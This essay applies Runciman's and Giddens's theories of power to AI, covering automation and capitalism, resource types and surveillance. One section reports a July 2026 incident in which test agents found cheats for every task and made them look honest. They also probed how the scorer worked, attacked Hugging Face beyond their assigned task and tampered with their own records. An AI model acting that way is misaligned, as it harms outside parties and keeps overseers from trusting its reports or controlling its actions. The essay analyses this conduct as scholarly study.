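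Better instructions can still increase power when the reasons for obeying stay the same. Before the telegraph, governments had to let diplomats and naval commanders abroad make many decisions themselves. Afterwards they could send orders in time to affect those decisions, and one American admiral complained that the telegraph had turned him into "a damned errand boy". His government got more obedience from him without gaining any new means of punishing or paying him.

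This is the best argument for treating control of information as a separate dimension, and AI makes it stronger. If two employers pay the same wages but only one has agents that can direct every worker minute by minute, that employer can get more done. But if both stopped paying, their workers would leave, however good the instructions were. The agents therefore give the employer more economic power for the same money, which means a larger *e* rather than an additional dimension.

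People follow some instructions that have no economic, ideological or coercive backing. A driver may turn left when a navigation app gives that direction, with no wage, punishment or reverence involved. If the driver does so only because they trust the app's directions to be accurate, this is close to persuasion, and the influence ends when the driver stops trusting the app. It would become more like one of Runciman's kinds of power if an insurer charged people more for ignoring the app.

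Restrictions are harder to classify than instructions. A locked door stops people without offering them anything or threatening them, and it works even if they refuse to comply. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' devices after discovering that it had sold them by mistake. A model's refusal of a request is also a restriction. We can classify these cases by what allowed someone to impose the restriction. Amazon could delete the books because it controlled the service that its customers had bought into, which is economic power. If a law required every model to refuse certain requests, the restriction would rest on the state's means of coercion.

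Incentives, by contrast, fit all three headings. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples are money (economic), legal punishment (coercive) and shame (ideological). They also say that carrying out tasks isn't enough without "background power resources", such as money, the authority to impose legal sanctions, and reputation. Their list therefore describes how people use power, which is compatible with Runciman's account of what power rests on.

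Shevlane and Dafoe also rate writing, cameras, and walls, doors and locks highly as GPPTs. Doors are not usually considered a kind of power, though prisons and palaces would be useless without them. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI in many areas to be a "force multiplier for existing forms of authority", so spreading the technology more widely need not spread power. For example, a state can fine people and a shopkeeper can't, though both may have good models.

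Their paper predates today's agents, and it leaves robots and text generation out of its main list of capabilities to focus on those that apply most generally. Agents can now do much of the acting as well as the judging. That makes AI far more powerful than the technology they described, but the agents' owner would still need a reason for other people to comply, or a way to do without their compliance.

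### How capitalism could end without a fourth kind of power

If agents and machines did most of the work, employers would no longer need most employees to comply. This would be a bigger change under Runciman's definition of capitalism than under most others. He defines capitalism as a mode of production in which enterprises compete for profit in the market and recruit formally free labour for regular employment. "Formally free" means that workers may legally refuse or leave a job, even if they badly need the money. He takes the idea from Weber but leaves open who owns the means of production, so the employer could be a state.

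The argument has five steps:

1. An economy is capitalist, by this definition, only if formally free wage-labour is dominant in it as a whole. Ancient Rome had hired building workers and medieval France had seasonal grape-pickers, but Runciman regards both as marginal.
2. Suppose that AI takes over most of what employees do now, and that paid jobs become as marginal as grape-picking was then.
3. The agents don't count as formally free labour. They sign no contract, earn no wage and cannot resign.
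4. The economy would then have stopped being capitalist in Runciman's sense, even if private companies still competed for profit.
5. What replaced capitalism would be another way of distributing economic power. People who owned models, chips and land would have more of it, and people who had lived by selling their labour would have less.

Only step 5 matters for the typology. Runciman's list supports it, because serfdom and wage-labour are both forms of economic power. Wage-labour transformed society when it displaced serfdom, but it did not add a new kind of power. AI could likewise displace wage-labour without adding one.

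On a definition based on private ownership, an economy where a few companies own nearly everything and employ nearly nobody would be capitalism at its most extreme. The disagreement is partly about what the word "capitalism" means, but Runciman's definition draws attention to workers' bargaining power. When employers need workers, they have to offer them something, and the workers can refuse. That bargaining power could disappear even if private ownership survived unchanged.

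Step 2 is much less certain. Machines have replaced particular kinds of labour for more than two centuries, and people have found other jobs. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI could be different because it automates cognitive tasks, can spread worldwide and is useful across the whole economy. He also thinks AI could bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom, so the end of capitalism in Runciman's sense need not be bad for former employees. Much would depend on whether they received a share of what the machines produced.

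Such a change would probably have no clear date. Runciman regards the transition to capitalism as complete only when observers of every theoretical persuasion can agree that wage-labour is dominant. By the same standard, capitalism would end when they could all agree that wage-labour was no longer dominant. In late 2026, wage-labour is plainly still dominant.

Ideological and coercive power might not change when economic power does. Runciman thinks capitalism fits most naturally with a liberal mode of persuasion and a democratic mode of coercion, but could also coexist with theocracy or a socialist state. An economy run by AI agents might also be compatible with several political systems. But Runciman also holds that the three modes always influence one another. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour, or the taxes on their wages, would have less reason to listen to them.

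### What would make the change spread

Runciman explains how one mode of production replaces another with a theory modelled on natural selection. In his theory, selection acts on practices, which play the part that genes play in biology, whereas earlier social Darwinists thought whole societies or groups competed to survive. A practice spreads if it gives an advantage to the roles that carry it. People may invent a practice deliberately, but their reasons for inventing it don't explain its success.

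*Social selection and imposed behaviour* (2009), a chapter from one of Runciman's later books, describes an entrepreneur in an economy where people make goods at home for merchants. The entrepreneur imposes wage-labour on a growing workforce, and competitors have to hire wage-workers too or leave the market. The same mechanism could now work against wage-labour. If one accounting firm replaced most of its staff with AI agents and halved its fees, its rivals would have to follow or lose their clients, even if they would rather keep their employees. The chapter adds that no single practice is "for" a mode of production, so we shouldn't expect one invention to mark the end of wage-labour. Renting agents by the task, letting them hire other agents, and dropping human approval of their work could each spread separately.

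The sociologist Michael Rustin criticised the theory for making only cursory use of recent evolutionary biology, and thought many of the links between biological and social explanation remained unclear. In his reply, Runciman agreed that his second volume should have paid more attention to evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies such as cooperation survive among competitors. He also accepted that he had failed to consider how social selection relates to cultural selection, in which beliefs and values spread through imitation and learning.

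The second omission matters for AI because people adopt it in both ways. A manager may bring in agents because a competitor is undercutting the firm, or because every other manager seems to be doing it. Practices that spread by imitation can become very common without being better than what they replaced. We can't tell just from the number of companies using agents whether adoption spread through competition or imitation.

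Other critics doubt that the evolutionary language explains anything. In *A hard struggle for social evolution*, his review of the second volume, Giddens (1990) argues that one could analyse all of Runciman's material perfectly well without terms like "adaptation" and "competitive advantage". Crouch thinks Runciman may never have solved the problem of judging an institution's fitness only after it has survived or disappeared. Whether or not AI agents replaced most employees, it would be easy to say afterwards that the outcome showed how fit the practice had been.

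With AI, though, employers can measure the supposed advantage in advance by comparing what agents and employees cost for the same work and how often each makes mistakes. If competition drives the change, wage-labour should shrink first where agents are cheaper and good enough, and where customers can easily switch to another firm. Government offices and universities, which face less competition, should change more slowly. If they replaced their staff just as fast, imitation or orders from above would be a better explanation than competition.

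## Is AI an allocative or an authoritative resource in Giddens's scheme?

If an accounting firm replaces its clerks with AI agents, Runciman can describe the change as one means of production displacing another. The change is harder to describe in Giddens's scheme, because he sorts resources by whether they give someone command over things or over people, and an agent at first appears to be a thing but does a person's work.

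### Two kinds of resource

In *The Nation-State and Violence*, Giddens (1985) defines power as "transformative capacity", the ability to intervene in events and alter them in some way. This is wider than Weber's definition because it doesn't mention resistance. A laboratory whose model proves a theorem has power in Giddens's sense, even if the proof doesn't help the laboratory get its way against anyone.

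People exercise this power by drawing on resources. Giddens (1981), in *A Contemporary Critique of Historical Materialism*, divides them into allocative resources, which give command over objects, and authoritative resources, which give command over people. He lists three major forms of each. The last column of the table is an inference about AI.

| Type | Form | What Giddens means by it | Possible AI example |
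|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Material features of the environment | Raw materials and sources of energy | Electricity for data centres |
| Allocative | Means of material production | Instruments of production, technology | Chips and model weights |
| Allocative | Produced goods | Things people make from the other two | Products that agents design or make |
| Authoritative | Organisation of social time-space | Where and when people do things | A model that sets workers' shifts and routes |
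| Authoritative | Production and reproduction of the human body | How a society distributes people across time and space | A model that decides which hospital gets which nurses |
| Authoritative | Organisation of life-chances | Who gets the chance to develop and express themselves | A model that selects university applicants |

Giddens calls the distinction "wholly analytical", meaning that it separates two aspects of power, and one thing can have both. A dam controls nature by holding back a river, but it also lets whoever runs it decide which farmers downstream can plant. The same AI system can therefore go in both halves of the table.

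Giddens also treats resources as features of a whole society rather than possessions of individuals, and he thinks they work only when people draw on them. A warehouse full of chips would give its owner very little power without engineers, electricity companies and courts that recognise the owner's title. Giddens calls control of allocative resources "property" when shared meanings and norms support it, and he calls control of authoritative resources "authority" under the same condition. A company's control of chips and weights is mainly property, while its managers' control of the engineers who train the model is authority.

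Giddens's earlier definition classifies authoritative resources by their effect, which is command over people. Three years later, *The Constitution of Society* classifies them by their origin, the coordination of what human agents do. A foreman's command over a crew is authoritative under both definitions, because it comes from organising people and also consists in organising them. The definitions give different results for a model that gives 500 couriers their routes. Whatever the model adds to the employer's power is allocative by origin, because it comes from machines, and authoritative by effect, because it is command over the couriers.

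### Commanding machines that do people's work

Suppose an insurer employs 60 people to handle claims. It uses money to hire them and then has to organise them by fixing their hours, putting supervisors over them and promoting the good ones, so its money becomes command over people. Giddens uses money to illustrate his view that rules and resources are convertible into one another. If the insurer replaces the handlers with AI agents, it spends the money on computing instead and can still answer the claims without first turning money into command over staff.

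If we classify the agents by what the insurer commands, they are entirely an allocative resource. They are technology, which Giddens explicitly lists as allocative, and they run on hardware that somebody owns. His distinction depends on who or what receives a command, regardless of how it is given. The agents therefore remain allocative even if managers instruct them in plain English, divide work among them and check the results, much as they would when managing people.

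Doing people's work is not enough to make the agents an authoritative resource. The case for calling them authoritative is that the insurer once needed authority over 60 people to get its claims answered, and now it gets the same result from agents. But an excavator does the work of dozens of labourers, and nobody would call it an authoritative resource. By that reasoning most industrial machinery would be authoritative, yet Giddens classed technology as allocative after two centuries in which machines had replaced human labour.

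The argument is better if it classifies an AI agent by whether there are people at the end of the chain of command. An agent that writes software in place of a programmer has nobody under it, so it remains allocative. An agent that does a foreman's job, telling warehouse workers where to go and how fast, organises other people's time and movement. The chips it runs on are still an allocative resource, but the employer now uses them to command people, and that command is an authoritative resource. If the foreman agent directs only other agents, it has no command over people, even if the arrangement has ranks and deadlines like an office.

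The insurer's agents are a mixed case. The insurer no longer has staff to command in that department, but the agents decide who receives money after a fire or an illness, and a refusal can change what a claimant is able to do for the next ten years. This is a small part of what Giddens calls the organisation of life-chances. The human handlers had the same effect on claimants, so the insurer now has fewer authoritative resources over its staff and roughly the same over its customers.

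On this second reading, AI also fits Giddens's categories, since allocative and authoritative resources together cover everything the agents do, but the balance between the two changes. Giddens argues that they combine differently in different kinds of society. Coordinating authoritative resources was decisive in non-capitalist societies, while allocative resources took on a special importance under capitalism. A company staffed mostly by agents would go further in the capitalist direction, because it could get complicated work done with hardly any authority over employees.

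Giddens's terms also describe fairly well the ruler who has no human staff, a case that doesn't fit Weber's types of authority. Rulers have always needed authoritative resources over their officials to have any over their subjects. This ruler would replace the officials with an allocative resource and use it to command the subjects directly. Describing this doesn't require a third kind of resource, though it leaves open whether the subjects would comply.

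### Could an AI agent be an actor?

Both readings treat AI agents as things. Giddens allows for another reading when he remarks in passing that "not all agents are human beings". He doesn't explain there which others he has in mind, though animals are one possibility. Elsewhere he quotes a dictionary definition of an agent as anyone who "exerts power or produces an effect", but this is too broad to settle the question, since even an acid produces an effect. His remark therefore leaves room for AI agents but doesn't establish that they qualify.

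In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens defines agency by capability and doesn't require intention. A person is the agent of an event if they could, at any point, have acted differently, and if the event would not have happened without their intervention. If a submarine officer tries to change course but pulls the wrong lever and sinks a battleship, the officer is still the agent of the sinking. Someone who loses all ability to make a difference is no longer an agent.

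One might object that an AI agent can't act differently because its training determines what it does. Giddens answers a similar argument about people whose circumstances leave them no choice. He says they still act, whereas someone who blinks when something moves close to the eye only reacts. A worker who takes the only job in town has acted, however predictable the decision was. This answer may not apply to AI, though, because Giddens assumes that the worker understands the situation, and whether an AI agent understands anything is part of the question.

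For that reason his other condition, knowledgeability, matters more. Giddens thinks people know a great deal about the conditions and consequences of what they do. They monitor their own conduct as they go, and can usually give reasons for it if asked. Most of their knowledge is practical, and they couldn't put it into words. He considers the knowledge found in nature "in the form of coded programmes" distant from these human cognitive skills.

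The phrase sounds as if it excludes software, but Giddens was discussing things in nature that reproduce themselves, and nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line as a programme. His own example of understanding a rule is more favourable to AI. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, he imagines someone who writes down a series of numbers that follows the formula *n*² + *n* − 1:

1, 5, 11, 19, 29, …

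A second person understands the formula if they can continue the sequence correctly, here with 41, whether or not they can state the formula. Giddens rejects the idea that understanding is a further mental process alongside this ability. Developers train language models by having them continue text, and the models can now do this in situations that nobody prepared them for. By this standard, many of these models understand a large number of rules.

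However, Giddens also describes human agents as having bodies, daily routines and some unconscious motives, and as relying on a sense that the world is as it appears to be. AI agents don't have this kind of life. It isn't clear whether Giddens considered these features essential to all agency or only to human agency, and in 1984 he had little reason to separate the two.

Some recent theorists have extended Giddens's ideas to AI. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026), a framework for information systems research, attributes "agency-like properties" to AI and proposes that people now collaborate with it instead of using it. It also calls AI systems "structural agents" because they produce organisational arrangements as well as reflecting existing ones. A system that decides who works with whom does produce an arrangement, but a wall between two offices also affects who works with whom,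 so producing an arrangement doesn't show that something is an actor. An AI system's behaviour when its instructions don't cover a situation, or when it comes up against a rule, is better evidence of whether it is one.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face provides some of this evidence. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Many had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. About 700 agents went on to take part in the attack.

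*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked for every task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. They mainly hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

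METR bases words like "hoped" and "expected" largely on the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. This evidence has limits. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also tampered with small parts of their own records. A model's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour, though Giddens notes that people's stated reasons can also differ from their real ones.

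The allocative reading treats the agents as objects under command, but nobody commanded this attack. Giddens thinks resources work only when actors draw on them, so the agents weren't serving as OpenAI's resource while they were breaking into another company. That doesn't make them actors, because an object can also stop serving as a resource, as a lorry does when it rolls downhill with no driver.

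Unlike a lorry, these agents changed direction because of something they had learned. When one of them posted a useful discovery on July 11, hundreds left what they were doing and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board in that period, over 90% took part. They also divided the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that could be traced to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job or telling others to stop, though these sometimes broke down in conflict.

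Coordination alone is weak evidence of knowledgeability, because bees also pass on discoveries and divide labour, and "coded programmes" seems a fair description of how they do it. The agents' treatment of rules is stronger evidence. METR found that they often recognised the attack as outside their assigned task, and one wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Some expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely limited what they did. Much of their other work aimed to make a cheat look like an honest solution. Giddens describes norms as boundaries that people can manipulate as well as respect, and the agents treated the rules of the test in this way.

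The investigators also found differences in how individual agents behaved. One thought of an experiment that would reveal something about the scorer and prepared it, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Others tried the experiment. Another agent promised to give up its chance of success for the sake of the group, tried to put this off for two hours, and appears to have gone ahead after a third agent pressed it to keep its word. These differences don't prove that any agent could have acted otherwise, since dice also land differently from one throw to the next. But we can't prove this about people either, and Giddens asks only whether someone was able to intervene or hold back, and whether it mattered which they did. These agents seem to have been able to do both, and it mattered to the others.

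The agents' mistakes don't count against them. The agent that started the main message board was wrong about the scorer. It also apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and failed to see how far its own message had inspired them. But Giddens thinks all human knowledge has such limits, because people's actions have consequences that they neither intend nor notice.

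Two of Giddens's examples help with the question of who attacked Hugging Face. In one, a practical joker sets a cup on its saucer so that the next person to pick it up will probably spill the coffee. Giddens says the person who picks it up spills the coffee, even though only the joker wanted it spilled. In the other, someone switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler, who runs away, meets a policeman and spends a year in prison. The person who switched on the light alerted the prowler but did not put him in prison, because too much else had to happen in between.

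OpenAI's researchers resemble the person at the switch. They launched a test, and the attack followed days later, after a long series of steps they hadn't chosen. If the agents were only objects, on Giddens's account nobody carried out the attack, though hundreds of agents took part. It is more natural to say the agents carried it out. This needn't reduce OpenAI's legal responsibility, since the law can hold a company liable for harm its carelessness made possible.

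The agents therefore meet Giddens's conditions for agency much better than a lorry, an excavator or a swarm of bees, and it is hard to explain what happened if we call them objects. But they ran on somebody else's hardware, and early on July 12 a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

### Command over actors who aren't human

On the third reading, AI agents are actors, and control of them fits neither of Giddens's categories. Authoritative resources give command over "persons" in his 1981 definition, come from coordinating "human agents" in 1984, and concern the activities of "human beings themselves" in 1985. Allocative resources give command over objects, and an actor that isn't human is neither a person nor merely an object.

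One easy way to repair this failure is to stretch "persons" to include AI agents, which would make control of them an authoritative resource. A developer that trained agents, copied them and assigned them to data centres would then be doing something like what Giddens calls the production and reproduction of the human body. This would change the meaning of one word in his definition and keep his two types of resource.

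The historian William Sewell (1992) offers another repair in *A Theory of Structure*. He considers Giddens's distinction useful but obscure, and restates it as one between human and nonhuman resources. Nonhuman resources are objects, "animate or inanimate", that people can use to gain or keep power. A plough horse is a nonhuman resource even though it is alive and can refuse to move, so an AI agent would be one too, however well it reasoned. Sewell's list of human resources causes some difficulty, because it includes knowledge, dexterity and emotional commitments. Agents now have plenty of knowledge, and the ones in July gave up chances of success to help what they called their peers. The distinction between human and nonhuman is still clear, but knowledge is no longer found only on the human side.

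A more radical approach is to drop the line between people and things altogether. Actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop, treats humans and nonhumans alike as actors in the same networks. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for governing large societies of AI agents, considers the theory directly relevant to its subject. The theory would let us call the July agents actors, along with the servers and the message board. But Giddens's two types of resource depend on the difference between people and things, so without it we couldn't use them to classify AI.

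Sewell's repair seems better for now. Companies buy, copy and delete agents as property, and no court treats an agent as a person. If owners regularly had to bargain with agents over their refusals, there would be more reason to call control of them authoritative. Even then, Giddens's scheme could cover the case without a new category. Slaves were property and also people whom their owners had to command, and because the distinction between allocative and authoritative resources is analytical, owning slaves could involve both at once.

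### Meaning is a matter of rules

A language model's effect on how people interpret the world is harder to fit into either type. Giddens divides structure into rules and resources. The allocative and authoritative types are both resources, but he puts meaning among the rules. Rules determine what things mean, through what he calls codes of signification, and supply the norms by which people approve or punish conduct. A rule, for Giddens, is a procedure that people know how to apply, often without being able to state it, as most speakers do with the grammar of their language.

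One of Giddens's examples shows how a model could change meanings. One observer may call a group a "liberation movement" while another calls it a "terrorist organization". Giddens says that either term commits the speaker to a view, and that a supposedly neutral term also puts some distance between the speaker and the people involved. A model that summarises the news has to use some term for the group, and its developer can influence the choice through training. If millions of readers gradually adopt the same term, a code of signification has changed. The developer hasn't gained command over any object, and it needn't have told anyone what to do.

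Models can also affect norms. When a model declines a request and explains why, the user learns something about what counts as acceptable. Giddens warns against underestimating such informal sanctions, and thinks many apparently trivial conventions influence people's conduct more deeply than the law does. A chatbot's polite refusal is a very mild sanction, but someone who uses a chatbot all day may encounter refusals often.

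However, Giddens insists that we can't understand rules apart from resources. The developer can spread its preferred term only because it has the weights, the chips and many users. So although the change is in the rules, its cause is largely an allocative resource. Newspaper owners likewise needed a printing press and a way of delivering the paper before they could influence what anyone meant by a word.

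Sewell would count more of this as resources. Giddens says that structure is "virtual", existing only in people's memories and in what they do, but he also says that it includes resources such as factories, which exist in particular places. Sewell considers this a contradiction and resolves it by calling only the rules virtual. He renames them schemas and argues that people learn them from the real objects that embody them. Workers, for example, learn the terms of the capitalist labour contract from a factory's gate and time clock. Texts are resources too, because people can use them to gain power. On this view, model weights are a resource that embodies an enormous number of schemas, which the developer has drawn from other people's writing. What users learn from the model also becomes a resource, because Sewell counts people's knowledge as a human resource. But the schemas remain virtual,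 because they don't belong to any one time or place and people can apply them in new situations.

The result of the category test depends on how much of Giddens's theory we use. If the only categories are allocative and authoritative resources, AI's influence on meaning fits neither, whether we regard agents as objects, as substitutes for subordinates or as actors. But Giddens also classifies institutions, using four features of society: signification, legitimation and the two types of resource. When we begin with signification, we examine what he calls symbolic orders and modes of discourse, and then ask how these are connected with domination. A model's influence on the words people use belongs under signification, along with that of churches, schools and newspapers, so the fuller scheme covers all of this influence.

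## Do information storage, surveillance and the need for compliance change Giddens's answer?

Classing model weights as technology, and therefore as an allocative resource, leaves out the storage of information, which Giddens considers central to power. A clay tablet is an object too, but he doesn't treat the writing on it as just another material good.

### Granaries and lists

Giddens argues that power grows when a society "stretches" across time and space, so that some people can control what happens where they aren't present. Storage makes this possible, and Giddens distinguishes two kinds, one for each of his two types of resource. Farmers store allocative resources when they fill a granary, and in a sense when they plant a field, since the ground then holds next year's food. Storing authoritative resources means above all keeping and controlling information or knowledge.

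Without writing, people can store this information only in memory, which they refresh through myths and customs. Giddens's main example of the change to writing is Sumer, in ancient Mesopotamia, where scribes at first seem to have used writing only for administration. Tens of thousands of their wage lists, ration lists, tallies and monthly accounts survive. A ration list was a new way of coding information rather than a record of speech, and it let an official find out what a labourer had received last month without having met him. Kings later used lists to record their achievements in government and war, and these became the first written histories. The Inca ran an empire without writing, but they kept records on knotted cords.

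Giddens argues that surplus food gives nobody administrative power until someone coordinates it. He is objecting to the many accounts of the first states that begin with farmers growing enough extra food to support priests, soldiers and kings. He adds that specialised administrations often appeared where many of their subjects were badly deprived, and that seizing the "surplus" may have caused the deprivation. He also draws on Jane Jacobs, who argued that cities have often developed in societies with chronic hunger, and that early towns invented farming rather than growing out of it. Giddens calls her view controversial and accepts only part of it.

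Giddens's argument is more convincing about surplus than about information. It shows that extra food wasn't enough to create a state, but an official with complete ration records and no grain wouldn't have had much power either. He also limits the argument to non-capitalist societies, because he thinks allocative resources matter more under capitalism, so we can't infer from Sumer that information matters more than chips today.

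### Are model weights a store of this kind?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know but leaves out nearly all the detail. A model is a similarly incomplete summary of the text it learned from. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Unlike a library catalogue, a model can also rework what it summarises.

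By this description, model weights are a store of information far larger than any scribe kept, but they make a poor list. A scribe could look up one man's barley ration and correct it, but a developer can't reliably find or change a single fact in the weights, because training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers. Farrell and colleagues also point out that models tend to be least accurate about things that were rare in their training data, and most private individuals are rare in it. A government that wanted to keep track of a particular citizen would still need a database. A company's records of what each customer asks its chatbot are much more like the Sumerian lists than the model's weights are.

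Model weights are well suited to storing the skill of using a list. A list on a tablet had no effect until a scribe read it and an official acted on it. An AI agent can read a ration list, notice that two entries conflict, write to the labourer and correct the account. Rulers used to depend on trained people for this skill, and those people could forget it, sell it or resign, but a ruler who has the weights can copy it.

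Farrell and colleagues would probably reject this description, because they think large models are not agents and that making them bigger won't change this. In March 2025 they wrote that AI systems were very far from the human ability to act on a changing world, revise beliefs and form new goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against this view, because they changed their plans when one of them made a discovery and pursued an aim that nobody had given them. The comparison with bureaucracy still works, since a bureaucracy is a way of processing information and also consists of agents.

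It is sensible to count the information stored in a model's weights as an authoritative resource when it helps someone coordinate people. Giddens's phrase "information or knowledge" could cover everything in the weights, including how to make a new alloy, but then every engineering manual would be an authoritative resource, and his distinction between allocative and authoritative resources would lose most of its point. The same weights can be a means of production when a company uses them to design alloys, and a store of authoritative resources when a hospital uses them to schedule nurses. A developer who holds the weights therefore has more than a factory owner has in machinery, but everything the developer has still fits within Giddens's two types.

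### Surveillance and the shortage of readers

Giddens uses "surveillance" for two related activities: collecting and storing coded information about people to administer what they do, and supervising them directly. The term covers a hospital's patient records as well as a secret policeman's files. In *Administrative Power, Internal Pacification*, a chapter of *The Nation-State and Violence*, he calls surveillance the primary means by which nation-states concentrated authoritative resources. He dates this concentration partly by official statistics, which states began to collect systematically around the mid-eighteenth century.

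Collecting information is often easier than reading it. Suppose a state intercepts the messages of 50 million people who each send 20 a day, a billion messages in all. An official who spent ten seconds on each could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the state would need nearly 350,000 officials to read them all. By mid-2026, AI was answering PhD-level science questions for 0.04 cents each. If a model could read a message for the same price, reading a day's messages would cost $400,000.

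The state would still need some staff. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce a million false alarms a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 21,000 officials. That is a 94% cut in staff, and the state could cut further if it were willing to punish innocent people.

This kind of monitoring is already common in workplaces, where it is called algorithmic management. Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (2026), a literature review by the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, describes the practice as spreading and intensifying. The review covers simple rule-based software as well as systems that learn, so it is good evidence that automated surveillance is growing but doesn't show how much of the growth is due to advanced AI.

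### The four institutional clusters

Giddens also divides power in a second way, which may place AI differently. He argues that four "institutional clusterings" shaped modern societies, and that none is wholly reducible to the others. The definitions below come from *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), and the last two columns are inferences.

| Cluster | Giddens's definition | Mann's nearest source | Example involving AI |
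|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Control of information and social supervision | Political | Agents that check tax records or assign shifts |
| Capitalism | Capital accumulation in competitive labour and product markets | Economic | Companies that sell access to models |
| Industrialism | Transformation of nature, with machines in a central role | Economic | Data centres, and agents that run a factory |
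| Military power | Control of the means of violence, in an age of industrialised war | Military | Models that choose targets |

Giddens's list looks a lot like Mann's. Both writers separate armed force from government, and neither treats the economy as the cause of everything else. But Giddens describes only modern societies, while Mann's sources of power apply to all of history. Surveillance is also broader than Mann's political power, which belongs only to states. A company that monitors how its customers use a model practices surveillance too.

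Giddens has no cluster for ideology, so a model's influence on what people believe has no obvious place here. He uses "control of information" mainly for information about people that helps someone administer them, rather than for influence over what they believe. His wider theory deals with meaning under "signification".

The biggest difference for AI is that Giddens separates capitalism from industrialism. He defines a machine as an artefact that uses inanimate power to accomplish set tasks, and says that industrialism includes places where electricity is the only source of power and microcircuits are the only mechanised devices. This describes a data centre almost perfectly. Capitalism centres on the relation between private owners of capital and wage workers without property. If AI agents replaced most employees, industrialism would advance while capitalism, by this definition, declined.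 Runciman's definition also makes capitalism depend on wage-labour, but Giddens's clusters let us describe industrialism growing as capitalism shrinks. In Giddens's two-resource scheme, both changes would mainly involve allocative resources.

The clusters also affect one another. Giddens thinks that as states became better at watching their populations, they relied less on violence at home and their armies turned towards other states. Martin Shaw, in *Global Society and International Relations*, calls this the most influential of the new accounts of the state. If Giddens is right, a government with very good AI surveillance might seldom need to use force against its citizens, and we could learn little about their freedom from the absence of soldiers on the streets.

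### Why the powerful need compliance

In Giddens's account, what executives or ministers can do with their resources depends on getting other people to comply, so he half believes powerful people who complain that they have little room to act. The people below them develop strategies of their own, and he calls this the dialectic of control. Prison staff, for example, have to make deals with inmates to keep a prison running. Dickie-Clark (1984), in *Anthony Giddens's Theory of Structuration*, explains that power is almost always unequal, but the weaker side almost always has some, with the possible exception of someone in a strait-jacket.

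Giddens also distinguishes the intensity of rule, meaning how severe its sanctions are, from its scope, meaning how much of people's lives it covers. Many traditional rulers could put a disobedient subject to death but had little influence over daily life beyond collecting what villages owed them. Modern states have much greater scope, and Giddens argues that this gives their subjects more opportunities to influence the state. A state that organises people's daily activities needs their cooperation, and they can ask for something in return. He thinks this is why nation-states tend towards "polyarchy", or rule by the many.

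He therefore matches each kind of citizens' rights with a kind of surveillance. People contest policing through civil rights in the courts, and the state's monitoring of society through political rights in parliament. They contest management through economic rights in the workplace, mainly by striking. Early factory workers gave up nearly all formal control of their work when they entered the factory, but an employer who depended on their coordinated labour was vulnerable if they withdrew it together.

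AI challenges Giddens's theory most where he argues that surveillance gives the ruled new openings to influence their rulers. He writes that surveillance "necessarily increases" the give and take between the two, but he has in mind a state that governs by mobilising people. A census works only if people answer it, whereas cameras and phone records don't require their cooperation. If AI agents read the images and records, the state needs fewer clerks as well. Surveillance could then grow without giving anyone a new opening to influence the state.

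Resistance may even help the people in charge. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), based on 37 interviews with managers at digital labour platforms, asks whether workers inadvertently strengthen the systems they are trying to resist. For example, if couriers find a way to get better-paid orders, the platform can use the record of their attempts to block it. Managers are a good source on the tricks they have caught, but they can't report the ones that still work unnoticed.

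### When nobody needs your work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without human participation. As AI takes over more of the work, that dependence weakens. Unions lose leverage over employers, and governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, labour and voluntary compliance. This could result from many separate decisions to use AI because it is cheaper or better, without any AI system seizing power.

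How much leverage a union loses depends on which tasks the agents can do. Suppose a strike normally costs a company $1 million a day. If agents can keep 80% of the business going, the strike costs $200,000 a day, and the company can hold out five times as long. But if the remaining 20% includes a safety check that every product needs before it leaves the factory, the strike still costs the full million. Workers could therefore keep a lot of bargaining power until agents learn the last essential task, and then lose it suddenly.

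Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals.

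Jedlička is right that people will probably resist, but they may not succeed. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts and had no good substitute for the writers. A strike after AI had learned to write acceptable scripts would have been much weaker. His examples are better evidence that people can win protective rules while employers still need their work.

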